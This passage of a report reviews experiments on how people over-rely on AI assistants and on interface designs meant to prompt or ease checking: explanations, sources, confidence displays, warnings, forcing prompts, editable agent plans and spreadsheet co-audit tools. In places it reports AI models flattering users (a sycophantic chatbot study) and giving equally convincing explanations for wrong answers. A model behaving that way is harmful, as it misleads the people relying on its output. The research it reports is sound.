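As the second line shows, a user who checks less when the assistant improves isn't necessarily careless. But how much checking is worthwhile also depends on how serious an error would be. If an error in a payroll file would take 100 hours to fix, even a 1% chance of one justifies an hour of checking.

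Many people say they consider others when they check AI output. In a 2025 survey of 1,000 American AI users, reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), 52.2% said they double-checked output to make sure it was accurate before sharing it, and 38.9% said an important or high-stakes subject was a reason to check. These are stated motives, so they don't show how much time people would spend checking to protect a colleague.

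Users also have to guess how likely an error is. An assistant can therefore help by making checking quicker or by giving users a better idea of which outputs are likely to be wrong.

### Explanations that expose the mistake

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people in five online maze experiments. In the main experiments, participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw an explanation that highlighted the AI's route through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

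In small and medium mazes, the explanation made no clear difference to how many wrong suggestions people accepted. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced over-reliance. Checking a highlighted route for a broken wall takes much less effort than solving a maze that large unaided, but a small maze is so easy to solve that the highlighting saves hardly any work.

The explanation also had to be easy to use. When it listed the route as written directions ("left, up, right"), people over-relied about as much as they did with no explanation. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue where it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong suggestions. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

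These explanations always showed the AI's actual route, including the mistake, whereas an office assistant's description of a formula may describe what the user asked for instead of what the formula does. A paragraph of reasoning is also more like the list of directions than the highlighted route, because the reader has to work through it. Copilot in Excel now provides links to the ranges it has changed, which should make checking easier, but the links don't show whether the new values are correct.

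### Explanations and sources in written answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations and sources help people judge written answers. The 308 participants each answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. The answer came on its own, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web, and they got no feedback on their answers.

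| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When Theta gave only an answer, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong by themselves. The differences between the rows therefore matter more than the acceptance rates themselves. Adding an explanation raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Adding sources raised acceptance of right answers by about 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10.

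The explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones because they were equally convincing for both. On a 7-point scale, participants rated Theta's justification an average of 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to explain why each answer was correct, and it gave plausible explanations for both right and wrong ones. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a confident tone and a well-structured response can make a language model seem like an expert, whatever the quality of its answer.

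A source can help people more because it comes from outside the model. If the answer is wrong, a good source will contradict it. In comments after the experiment, 45 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when its answer conflicted with its sources.

Participants opened a link in only 26% of the cases where one was available, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When people opened a link, they still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, compared with 76% when they didn't. Some of that difference may be because the people who chose to click were more careful anyway. People also spent about twice as long on a question when they opened a link, 2.1 minutes compared with 1.1.

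In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people thought aloud while they used ChatGPT. They opened sources much more often, in 64% of cases, possibly because a researcher was watching. One of them accepted a wrong answer about grains of rice on a Go board, then learned from the sources that ChatGPT had assumed the wrong board size.

These 16 people also tried follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain step by step or to say why it might be wrong. They kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, so the follow-ups more often made people surer of their answer than led them to change it.

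Sometimes an explanation contradicts its own answer. Theta wrongly answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained such a contradiction. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways.

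Sources without an explanation gave the best results in this experiment, but that depends on Theta's being wrong half the time. The acceptance rates can be used to estimate how people would do with a more accurate system:

| What came with the answer | Final answers right if the AI is right 50% of the time | Final answers right if the AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.5% | 62.7% |
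| Explanation | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 51.5% | 74.2% |

With the more accurate system, the combination of explanation and sources does best, because rejecting right answers becomes a bigger problem than accepting wrong ones. A person who accepted every answer would be right 90% of the time. The estimate assumes that people would accept answers from both systems at the same rates, although they would probably come to trust the better one more.

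### When the source is irrelevant or invented

All of Theta's links led to real, relevant pages. Kim and colleagues suggest that fake or irrelevant sources could do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy, but they didn't test this.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) compared valid citations with random ones. People trusted answers with random citations less, so at least some of them noticed that something was wrong. They also trusted answers with one or five citations more than answers with none, but they didn't trust answers with five citations more than answers with one.

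In other experiments, people tended to trust answers with references even when the references were irrelevant or made up, but their trust fell once they checked them, according to the summary of earlier research in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025). *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they give an answer little support. Seeing a source may reassure even people who never open it.

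Users can spot a link to a nonexistent page as soon as they click it, but an irrelevant source takes longer to detect. Suppose an assistant gives a supplier's notice period as 30 days and links to a 40-page contract that never mentions notice. The user would have to read all 40 pages to be sure. For most users, the risk of a wrong notice period doesn't justify that much work.

Showing the relevant passage beside the answer would make the answer much quicker to check. In interviews with eight AI users, Warren and colleagues found that people preferred excerpts to bare links because excerpts took less effort to check. An excerpt helps only if the software copies it from the document, since a model that invents a detail, such as a notice period, could also invent the sentence that supports it.

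### What models know and what people think they know

When a model chooses between possible answers, it assigns a probability to each. These probabilities roughly indicate how likely the chosen answer is to be right, but the model's written answer may not convey this information. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probabilities with the confidence of people who saw only the model's explanation. The 301 participants judged answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old models.

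One measure was calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To calculate it, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap in each group and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose someone is 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 36 (60%) are right, and 50% confident in 40 answers, of which 20 (50%) are right. The gaps are 30 points and zero, so the calibration error is 18 points (0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0). People's calibration error was much larger than the models'. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

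The other measure was how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random would give 50%.

| Model | Model's probabilities | People who read its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.1% | 58.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 74.6% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.1% | 59.2% |

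People did only slightly better than guessing, while the models' probabilities contained a useful signal that never reached them.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Across the three models, people separated right from wrong answers 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time when they saw only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence. A long justification for a figure in a budget may therefore lead people to trust the figure more than they should.

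Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording of the models' explanations, which began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident when the wording was more certain. Among the cases where the wording matched the model's probability, people's confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

The matched wording didn't make people's final answers more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to answer the questions themselves, so recognising a doubtful answer didn't help them find a better one. In an office, a user who doubts a figure can often check it in the file, so the wording might be more useful there.

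### Showing where the doubt lies

A good signal of doubt could save users a lot of checking. Suppose 5 of an assistant's 100 answers are wrong, each undetected error wastes 60 minutes, and each check takes 10 minutes. Checking every answer would take 1,000 minutes and prevent a loss of 300. Suppose the assistant then marks 10 answers as doubtful, including 4 of the 5 wrong ones. Checking only those 10 would take 100 minutes and prevent a loss of 240. If the assistant marked 10 answers at random, they would include half an error on average, so checking them would still take 100 minutes but prevent a loss of only 30.

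The signal therefore has to indicate when the model is likely to be wrong, and a model's own statement of confidence often doesn't. In *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, the confidence that ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 reported had no clear relationship with whether their answers were right. Gor and colleagues found much the same when agents in their trivia tournaments disagreed with humans. Steyvers and colleagues instead used the models' internal probabilities, which earlier research had found more accurate than asking a model how sure it is.

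The wording used to express uncertainty can also affect how much people rely on a model. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a model when it was wrong. The more impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

People interpret confidence percentages in different ways, even though numbers look precise. Some of Warren and colleagues' interviewees took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer and that it did not need checking again. The same percentage could therefore affect whether users check an answer, depending on how they interpret it.

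Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 5,151 American AI users each saw a screenshot of a chatbot's right or wrong answer to a question about gardening, physics or medicine. The answer came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, sources combined with cautious or confident wording, or no indicator. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

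People reacted only slightly to the confidence indicators. On a 5-point scale, they rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 and those marked low-confidence at 3.62, and ratings often didn't differ clearly from those for answers with no indicator. The difference between right and wrong answers was about the same size. The wrong answer to the physics question multiplied a force by a mass instead of dividing, and gave an acceleration of 8 instead of 2. The source icons also had little effect, but participants saw only a picture and couldn't open them.

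These results limit what designers can expect from a small label. However, the experiment measured opinions, not behaviour, so it doesn't show whether people would have used the answers. It also showed each person only one answer, whereas an office worker who sees the same label every day can learn over time whether it means anything.

Some designs mark doubtful passages instead of whole answers. If an assistant's confidence is high for a supplier's name but low for the delivery date, it could highlight only the date. Warren and colleagues cite one earlier study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more correct answers. In another, highlighting based on how factual each passage was made answers easier to check and increased people's trust.

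Villavicencio and colleagues compared three ways of showing a language model's uncertainty. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, along with the model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could open links and search the web. One group saw no sign of uncertainty, while the others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words, darker where the model had been less certain.

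| Display of uncertainty | Times people accepted the AI's answer | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Individual words | 73.0% | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy, and the differences in that column are small enough to be due to chance. Word-by-word shading made people agree with the AI more often, the opposite of what a warning should do. One possible reason is that the shading reflected how likely the model was to choose each word, not how likely the statement was to be true. For example, a model may assign "about" a low probability because "roughly" would fit equally well, but assign a high probability to a wrong dose.

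People who saw the scores for reasoning steps opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group with no display, and searched the web less often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display let people judge the answer without looking elsewhere. This saved participants effort but didn't improve their accuracy. One participant saw no need to verify because the AI tool seemed "to summarize all key information".

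The questions were hard for people without medical training, and the researchers deliberately left the model's uncertainty estimates uncorrected, even when the model was overconfident. Better estimates on more familiar work might help more. But the experiment is still a reason to test any such display on users first, because people can rely on extra detail about uncertainty instead of checking the output.

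### Notices that AI can make mistakes

AI products commonly carry a standing notice that their output may be wrong. In December 2025, most Copilot Chat customers received a change that lets administrators put this notice in bold and add a link to their organisation's own AI policy (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft said it made the change in response to customer feedback. Its announcement doesn't mention any test of whether bold text makes people check the output more.

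A notice that appears with every answer doesn't help users decide which answers to check. If 5 answers in 100 are wrong, the notice appears on the 95 right ones too. A user who heeded it every time would check every answer, which in the earlier example takes 1,000 minutes to save 300. Users may learn to ignore the notice, as the operators Parasuraman and Riley describe ignored frequent false alarms. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises a similar concern about standard disclaimers repeated across many kinds of response.

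The notice repeats what most people already know. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025, and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they checked its output at least some of the time. These answers may overstate how careful people are, because someone who checks one answer in fifty also checks "some of the time".

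The best recent experiment on notices involved personal advice rather than office work. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a sycophantic chatbot, which tends to agree with and flatter the user. Some saw no label, and others saw one of three banners that stayed above the chat. A banner that only identified the chatbot as AI made no detectable difference to how people saw it. Banners that warned of its sycophancy made people rate it as less objective and its answers as worse, but had limited effect on how much its advice influenced them.

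Someone can therefore believe a warning and still follow the advice. But the experiment used conversations about personal conflicts, which have no correct answer to look up, so it can't show whether a specific warning would make people check a figure.

Warnings can work in some conditions. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier study in which plain-language disclaimers about the limits of language models reduced excessive trust. In Gu and colleagues' study, data analysts noticed problems in most of the faulty analyses after a warning, but the study had no unwarned group, so it can't show how much the warning helped.

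Kelley and colleagues also asked people to mark which parts of sample notices they found helpful. Respondents disliked general statements that AI makes mistakes and responded better to guidance to check the results. People don't always act on guidance they say is helpful, but more specific guidance could make checking easier. For example, if an assistant finds two price lists and uses the one from March, a notice could mention the newer list from June so the user knows which file to open.

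## Do tools that prompt or support checking reduce over-reliance?

Some of these tools reduce over-reliance, but the measured gains are smaller than users' enthusiasm suggests. In a 2021 experiment, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the interface made them think first, but they did no better overall. Newer tools for spreadsheets split formulas into parts, pause an agent at important steps or let users edit the agent's plan. In small studies, these tools made users feel more in control, but the quality of their spreadsheets hardly changed.

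### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a step in the interface that makes people think before they accept a suggestion. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt doctors who might otherwise settle on a diagnosis too quickly. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing functions on people who received advice about food from an AI.

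The 199 participants saw photos of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. It was wrong on a quarter of the questions because it failed to recognise the key ingredient. For example, it might overlook the rice on a plate and suggest replacing the carrots.

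Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing designs:

- Participants chose for themselves, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- Participants waited 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.
- Participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

In two simpler designs, the suggestion and its explanation appeared at once. Some participants also answered questions without any AI. The results for picking the right ingredient to remove were:

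| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people using it still did much worse than people with no AI. For the complete swap, which includes the choice of replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

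Forcing also made almost no difference to accuracy across all questions. The averages suggest that it led participants to catch more of the AI's errors but also to reject more of its good advice. When the AI was right, they must have chosen correctly about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once ((0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) ÷ 0.75) and about 67% of the time with forcing. If those rates held for an AI that was right 95% of the time, forcing would lower the share of correct choices from about 69% to 65%. Forcing could still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong suggestion does far more harm than rejecting a good one, as in a payroll file.

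Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. Those who liked or trusted a design more also tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong. The average preference scores were close, at 3.62 out of 5 for forcing and 3.78 for the simpler designs, so most people didn't strongly dislike the extra step. But a company that chose a design by user ratings alone could easily pick the one where people catch fewer errors.

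The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their share of fully correct swaps from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on tasks much closer to office work in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. In July and August 2025, they had 214 people review plans and drafts for five writing tasks. GPT-4o had produced these in advance, so everyone saw the same versions.

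| Task | Error planted in the plan |
|---|---|
| Write a short library notice (warm-up) | None |
| Analyse reviews of a productivity app | A wrong step |
| Write a persuasive essay from a source document | None |
| Reorganise the minutes of a city council meeting | A missing step |
| Summarise a news article | Irrelevant extra steps |

Each draft followed its plan and so repeated the plan's error. The researchers added no other errors to the drafts. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered the prompt for their group, rated the work again and wrote feedback on any problems. They could earn a bonus for good feedback.

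The 45 people in the assumptions group picked a step in the plan and identified what the AI had taken for granted. A step such as "sort the reviews by star rating" assumes that every review has a rating. The 50 people in the "what if" group chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. 59 people did both exercises, and 60 only clicked "Proceed".

Over-reliance meant accepting the work despite the planted error. It was lowest with the assumptions prompt and highest with the "what if" prompt. A difference this large would be unlikely if the two prompts worked equally well (p = 0.008). The effect size was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means a gap of at most about 19 percentage points because the groups were so similar in size.

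Neither group differed clearly from the people who just clicked "Proceed", so the experiment is reasonable evidence that questions about assumptions work better than "what if" questions, but not that either works better than no prompt. The statistical test also treated each person's three judgments as independent, which makes the result look somewhat more certain than it is.

An adjusted analysis in the appendix adds to the uncertainty because it reverses two results from the main analysis. It shows lower accuracy with the assumptions prompt (33%) than with the "what if" prompt (58%), and higher accuracy, not lower, on tasks with planted errors. Both reversals would make sense if the adjusted model had counted wrong judgments instead of right ones, but Ghosh and colleagues describe the two analyses as consistent and don't explain the difference.

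Sessions lasted about an hour. The researchers compared the mental load of the prompts but not the time they took. Overall load didn't differ clearly between the groups. People found the assumptions prompt less demanding than the two prompts together. They rated the combination as more helpful than either prompt alone, but it didn't clearly reduce over-reliance.

Interviews with 12 other people showed how a prompt can help. One participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking it. The assumptions prompt led them to return to the plan, where they noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information that wasn't in the source. Six of the 12 preferred the assumptions prompt, four preferred the "what if" prompt, and one preferred neither. One person called the assumptions prompt "more annoying than helpful".

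### Prompts that appear every day

An office worker might see the same prompt thousands of times and learn to click through it. The experiments were too short to test for this. Buçinca and colleagues' study took 15 minutes on average, and Ghosh and colleagues' participants saw prompts on only five tasks.

Errors were also common in both experiments. The food AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and three of the five writing tasks contained an error. If an office assistant is rarely wrong, almost all the prompts will interrupt people who have a correct answer, which is also the problem with standing notices. A 30-second wait before each of 40 suggestions a day would also take 20 minutes, most of the 26 minutes a day that UK civil servants estimated Copilot saved them.

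Software could show prompts only before risky actions, such as overwriting a column that other formulas use. It could also let users turn off requests to approve each action. Liang and colleagues recommend this based on their study of the TableTalk spreadsheet assistant, but say that buttons to stop or undo an agent's actions should always stay visible. Turning off the requests would spare experienced users some irritation, but users who need the requests may turn them off too.

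Involving users doesn't always add work. TableTalk builds a spreadsheet in stages and offers three possible next steps at each one. Compared with the study's baseline agent, it reduced the time participants spent thinking about how to carry out spreadsheet actions by 112 seconds, or 12.6% of total task time.

### Splitting a formula into parts

Prompts are meant to make people check more, while co-audit tools make checking easier. *Co-audit* (2023) describes several of these tools, including ColDeco, which Ferdowsi and colleagues built for spreadsheets. ColDeco splits a generated formula into helper columns that show the result of each part, and it describes each column in plain language. Users can therefore check how the formula works without reading it.

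*Co-audit* uses the example of a formula that builds people's initials. Suppose an assistant writes this version, with first names in column A, middle names in column B and last names in column C:

=CONCAT(CONCAT(LEFT(A2,1),".",LEFT(B2,1),"."),LEFT(C2,1),".")

LEFT takes the first letter of each name. The inner CONCAT joins the first two initials, and the outer one adds the last. A helper column for the inner part would look like this:

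| Row | First | Middle | Last | Helper column: first two initials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ada | Maria | Cole | A.M. | A.M.C. |
| 3 | Ben | James | Hart | B.J. | B.J.H. |
| 4 | Grace | | Lind | G.. | G..L. |

Grace Lind has no middle name, so the formula leaves two full stops in a row. The helper column shows that the mistake is in the inner part, before the formula adds the last name. To fix it, the assistant can replace LEFT(B2,1),"." with IF(B2="","",LEFT(B2,1)&"."), which leaves out the full stop when B2 is empty.

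In a table of 3,000 people, the user also has to find a row like Grace's. If one person in 100 has no middle name, ten randomly chosen rows have only about a 10% chance of including one. ColDeco's row summaries help by pointing out rows that may need a closer look. In the example table, that could be row 4, the only one with an empty cell.

Highlighting unusual rows works less well when a formula is wrong in every row. If an assistant leaves sales tax out of a column of prices, all the prices will be too low and none will stand out. Helper columns can still expose this mistake, because the user may notice that none of them contains the tax.

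A wrong description of a helper column could mislead the user, just as a wrong explanation of a whole formula can. But the column also shows values the spreadsheet calculated, so the user can check the description against them. The value "G..", for example, is evidence of how the formula treats an empty cell, even if the description is wrong.

### An agent that pauses at important steps

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, April 2026) presents Pista, an experimental Excel agent. Unlike ColDeco, which helps with a formula that already exists, Pista is meant to let users check the agent's decisions before it builds on them. It stops whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. For example, it would pause after choosing to summarise sales in a pivot table instead of with formulas.

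At each pause, Pista explains what it has done and shows the formula and the cells it reads and fills. The user can ask a question, request a change to that step alone or continue. If a change affects later steps, Pista redoes them in a separate branch and keeps the old version, so the user can compare the two.

Pista groups small operations into one step because people in an earlier trial found a long series of tiny steps tiresome. Five of the eight participants also hesitated to edit a step because they couldn't predict how the edit would affect the rest of the spreadsheet. Pista's branches are meant to make such edits feel less risky.

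In the main study, 16 people, mostly graduate students, each did one task with Pista and one with a version without these features. Both versions ran on Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. The tasks included looking up prices on another sheet, calculating weighted revenue and removing duplicates. The researchers scored each task's five parts separately.

| | Pista | Agent without the features |
|---|---|---|
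| Average share of the task completed | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Issues detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |

The difference in task success is tiny, about two more completed parts out of 80 across all sessions. The difference in detected issues is also small, at 34 compared with 28. Sabouri and colleagues report no significance test for either result.

The count of detected issues is also hard to interpret. It includes issues that the tool found as well as those that people found. It also isn't a detection rate, because it can rise when the agent makes more mistakes. For example, a user who finds three of ten mistakes has a higher count than one who finds two of four, but has missed a larger share.

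Participants reported much clearer benefits. They felt more in control with Pista, and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the result. They also explained what the agent had done in more detail. The researchers scored these explanations and found an average of 4.38 relevant points, compared with 2.94, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.015). People could therefore understand the work better without completing more of it correctly.

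Feeling more in control could even reduce checking. One participant trusted Pista more because they could see its steps, and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". That may be sensible if those steps were right. But only six of the 16 participants used the feature that shows formulas and data ranges, which gives the most direct evidence of whether a calculation is correct.

### Plans that users can edit

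An editable plan lists what the agent will do, so the user can correct it before the agent changes the file. Reviewing a plan takes less time than reviewing every step, but this works only if people notice when the plan is wrong.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this with 248 people and an agent that simulated six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. Users could sometimes repair a poor plan or correct a mistake while the agent worked. But taking part didn't make their trust match whether the agent had succeeded. The paper suggests that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong.

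A plan can look complete and still lack an important step. For example, a plan to total each customer's orders might be to collect the orders, group them by customer and add up the amounts. If nobody removes the cancelled orders, the totals will be too high. To notice this, the user has to think of a step that isn't in the plan.

In He and colleagues' study, user involvement also increased mental load and made people less confident in their decisions. In some tasks, users made the plan worse.

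In February 2026, Microsoft researchers had 24 people use a prototype of Copilot's plan mode in Excel and a version that started work immediately (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026, *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*). Both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In plan mode, the agent first asked questions, such as what period a budget should cover. It then proposed an editable plan of up to seven one-sentence steps and couldn't change the workbook until the user approved it.

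Participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, but only 10 of the 24 changed the first version of the plan, and only two of them edited it directly. Six participants used a button that let them run part of the plan and look at the result before continuing.

The finished workbooks were similar with both versions. Plan mode took longer (10.4 minutes on average, compared with 8.8), but people spent fewer turns correcting the spreadsheet afterwards (1.4 compared with 2.2). They generally preferred plan mode, and 14 spoke positively about being able to edit the plan. Kumar and colleagues suggest that controls can be valuable even to people who never use them, because they give a sense of control.

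People who gave detailed instructions at the start tended to enjoy the immediate version more. Others missed being able to change their minds as they worked. One participant said that if they really had to plan, they "might as well just do that" themselves.

This study can't show whether plans reduce over-reliance, because the tasks had no single right answer. Half the participants created a personal budget and a schedule, and the other half chose a film and a holiday from large tables. However, Kumar and colleagues warn that people who answer the agent's questions and accept its plan may let the agent decide what matters.

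A short plan also can't reveal every mistake. Kumar and colleagues left technical details out of theirs to make it easy to read. A step such as "calculate North's sales for 2025" would be correct even if the agent then wrote a formula that ignored the year, so the user would still have to check the workbook.

Microsoft has since released plan mode in Copilot in Excel, although edit mode remains the default. According to Kumar and colleagues, two other products had related features in June 2026. Claude for Excel could ask questions and present a plan, but only when the agent decided to, and the plan didn't stay on display. The spreadsheet agent Shortcut had a planning mode that turned the user's request into a detailed prompt. ColDeco and Pista are research prototypes, but Copilot links to the cells it has changed, which serves a similar purpose to Pista's highlighting.

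Forced pauses are rarer in finished products. The closest example in Excel is probably Copilot's request to confirm which work files it may use, which makes users look at the sources before they see the answer.

### Critiques beside the output

A provocation is a short critique or question that appears beside AI output. For example, one next to a supplier summary might read, "This price comes from the March list. Is there a newer one?" Users can ignore it, so it interrupts them less than a step they must complete.

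Research on related designs is somewhat encouraging. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which AI explanations phrased as questions helped people think more critically. They also cite work by Drosos and colleagues in which clarifying questions helped people examine their own assumptions and consider other solutions. Neither result shows how often a critique beside a draft would lead someone to catch an error in it.

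All eight participants in the early trial of Pista wanted a "second pair of eyes" to point out problems they hadn't considered, so Sabouri and colleagues made Pista suggest questions at each step. In the main study, however, at most about half the participants used these questions. Optional critiques annoy people less, but fewer people use them.

Specific critiques, like specific notices, are more useful than general ones. But the assistant can ask about the March price list only if it has detected that the list may be out of date.

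### Showing writers how much they have borrowed

Reflective writing interfaces show people how much an AI has influenced their text. In the main study of *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026), 47 people each wrote two pieces about a short story, one with an AI suggestion and one without. Their writing shared more words with the AI's text when they had seen it. The overlap (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.108 with the suggestion and 0.093 without it. Sentence structure and sentiment also moved closer to the AI's version.

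The effect came mainly from the task in which people saw a complete answer. When they saw only key points and a proposed structure, only the sentiment moved clearly closer. An assistant that offers an outline might leave more of the thinking to the writer, but other differences between the two tasks could explain part of the result.

Welzel and Vincent built an editor with a sidebar of bars showing how closely a draft matches any AI text the writer has pasted in. Four students tried it. One found it helpful for staying "mindful of my AI usage" and tried to lower the bars while writing. Another concluded from the bars that they could rely on the AI more.

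The sidebar's similarity score measures how much writers borrow from the AI, not whether they over-rely on it. Welzel and Vincent had checked that the AI suggestions contained no errors, so the writers who used them weren't accepting anything wrong. In an office, someone could lower the score by rewriting every sentence of an AI draft but still keep a wrong delivery date. Another employee could get a high score for copying a correct paragraph word for word, even though using it was a good decision.

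### Checking by a second model

If people don't have time to check an AI model's work, another model could do it for them, but it may make the same mistakes. In Khairy and colleagues' meeting study, two weaker models also failed more than half of the questions that GPT-5.2-chat had failed. Some questions are hard for any model, so even a checker from another company would share some of the first model's mistakes.

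An AI checker that can see the source may catch a mistake it would have made if it had answered the question itself. In the Pista study, Gemini 3.0 Flash edited the spreadsheet and listed its decisions for the user to review. Several participants reported that the list helped them find discrepancies they would have missed. However, the AI grader in Ma and colleagues' study missed the circular logic in some of the notebooks that another AI had helped build.

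The same problem can affect prompts to check. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o wrote both the plans and the questions about the plans' assumptions. People could write their own answers, but the choices they were offered couldn't include any assumption the model had missed.

A second model that looks for errors can also change how carefully people check. Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 summaries, 50 of which contain an error. Without the second model, the user catches 40% of the errors, leaving 30. With it, the user corrects every error the model finds but may stop checking the other summaries.

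| Share of errors the second model finds | Errors left if the user stops checking | Errors left if the user still catches 40% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 6 |
| 50% | 25 | 15 |
| 30% | 35 | 21 |

If the second model finds only 30% of the errors and the user stops checking, 35 errors remain, more than with no second model. The figures in the last column are also optimistic, because the errors the second model misses may be harder for people to spot too.

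Ordinary software can do some of these checks without sharing a language model's mistakes. A simple program could compare the dates and amounts in a meeting summary with those in the notes. It would flag "21 March" if the notes mentioned only 12 March, and the user could check that one date in seconds. It would miss an invented sign-off by the finance director, because that claim contains no date or amount.
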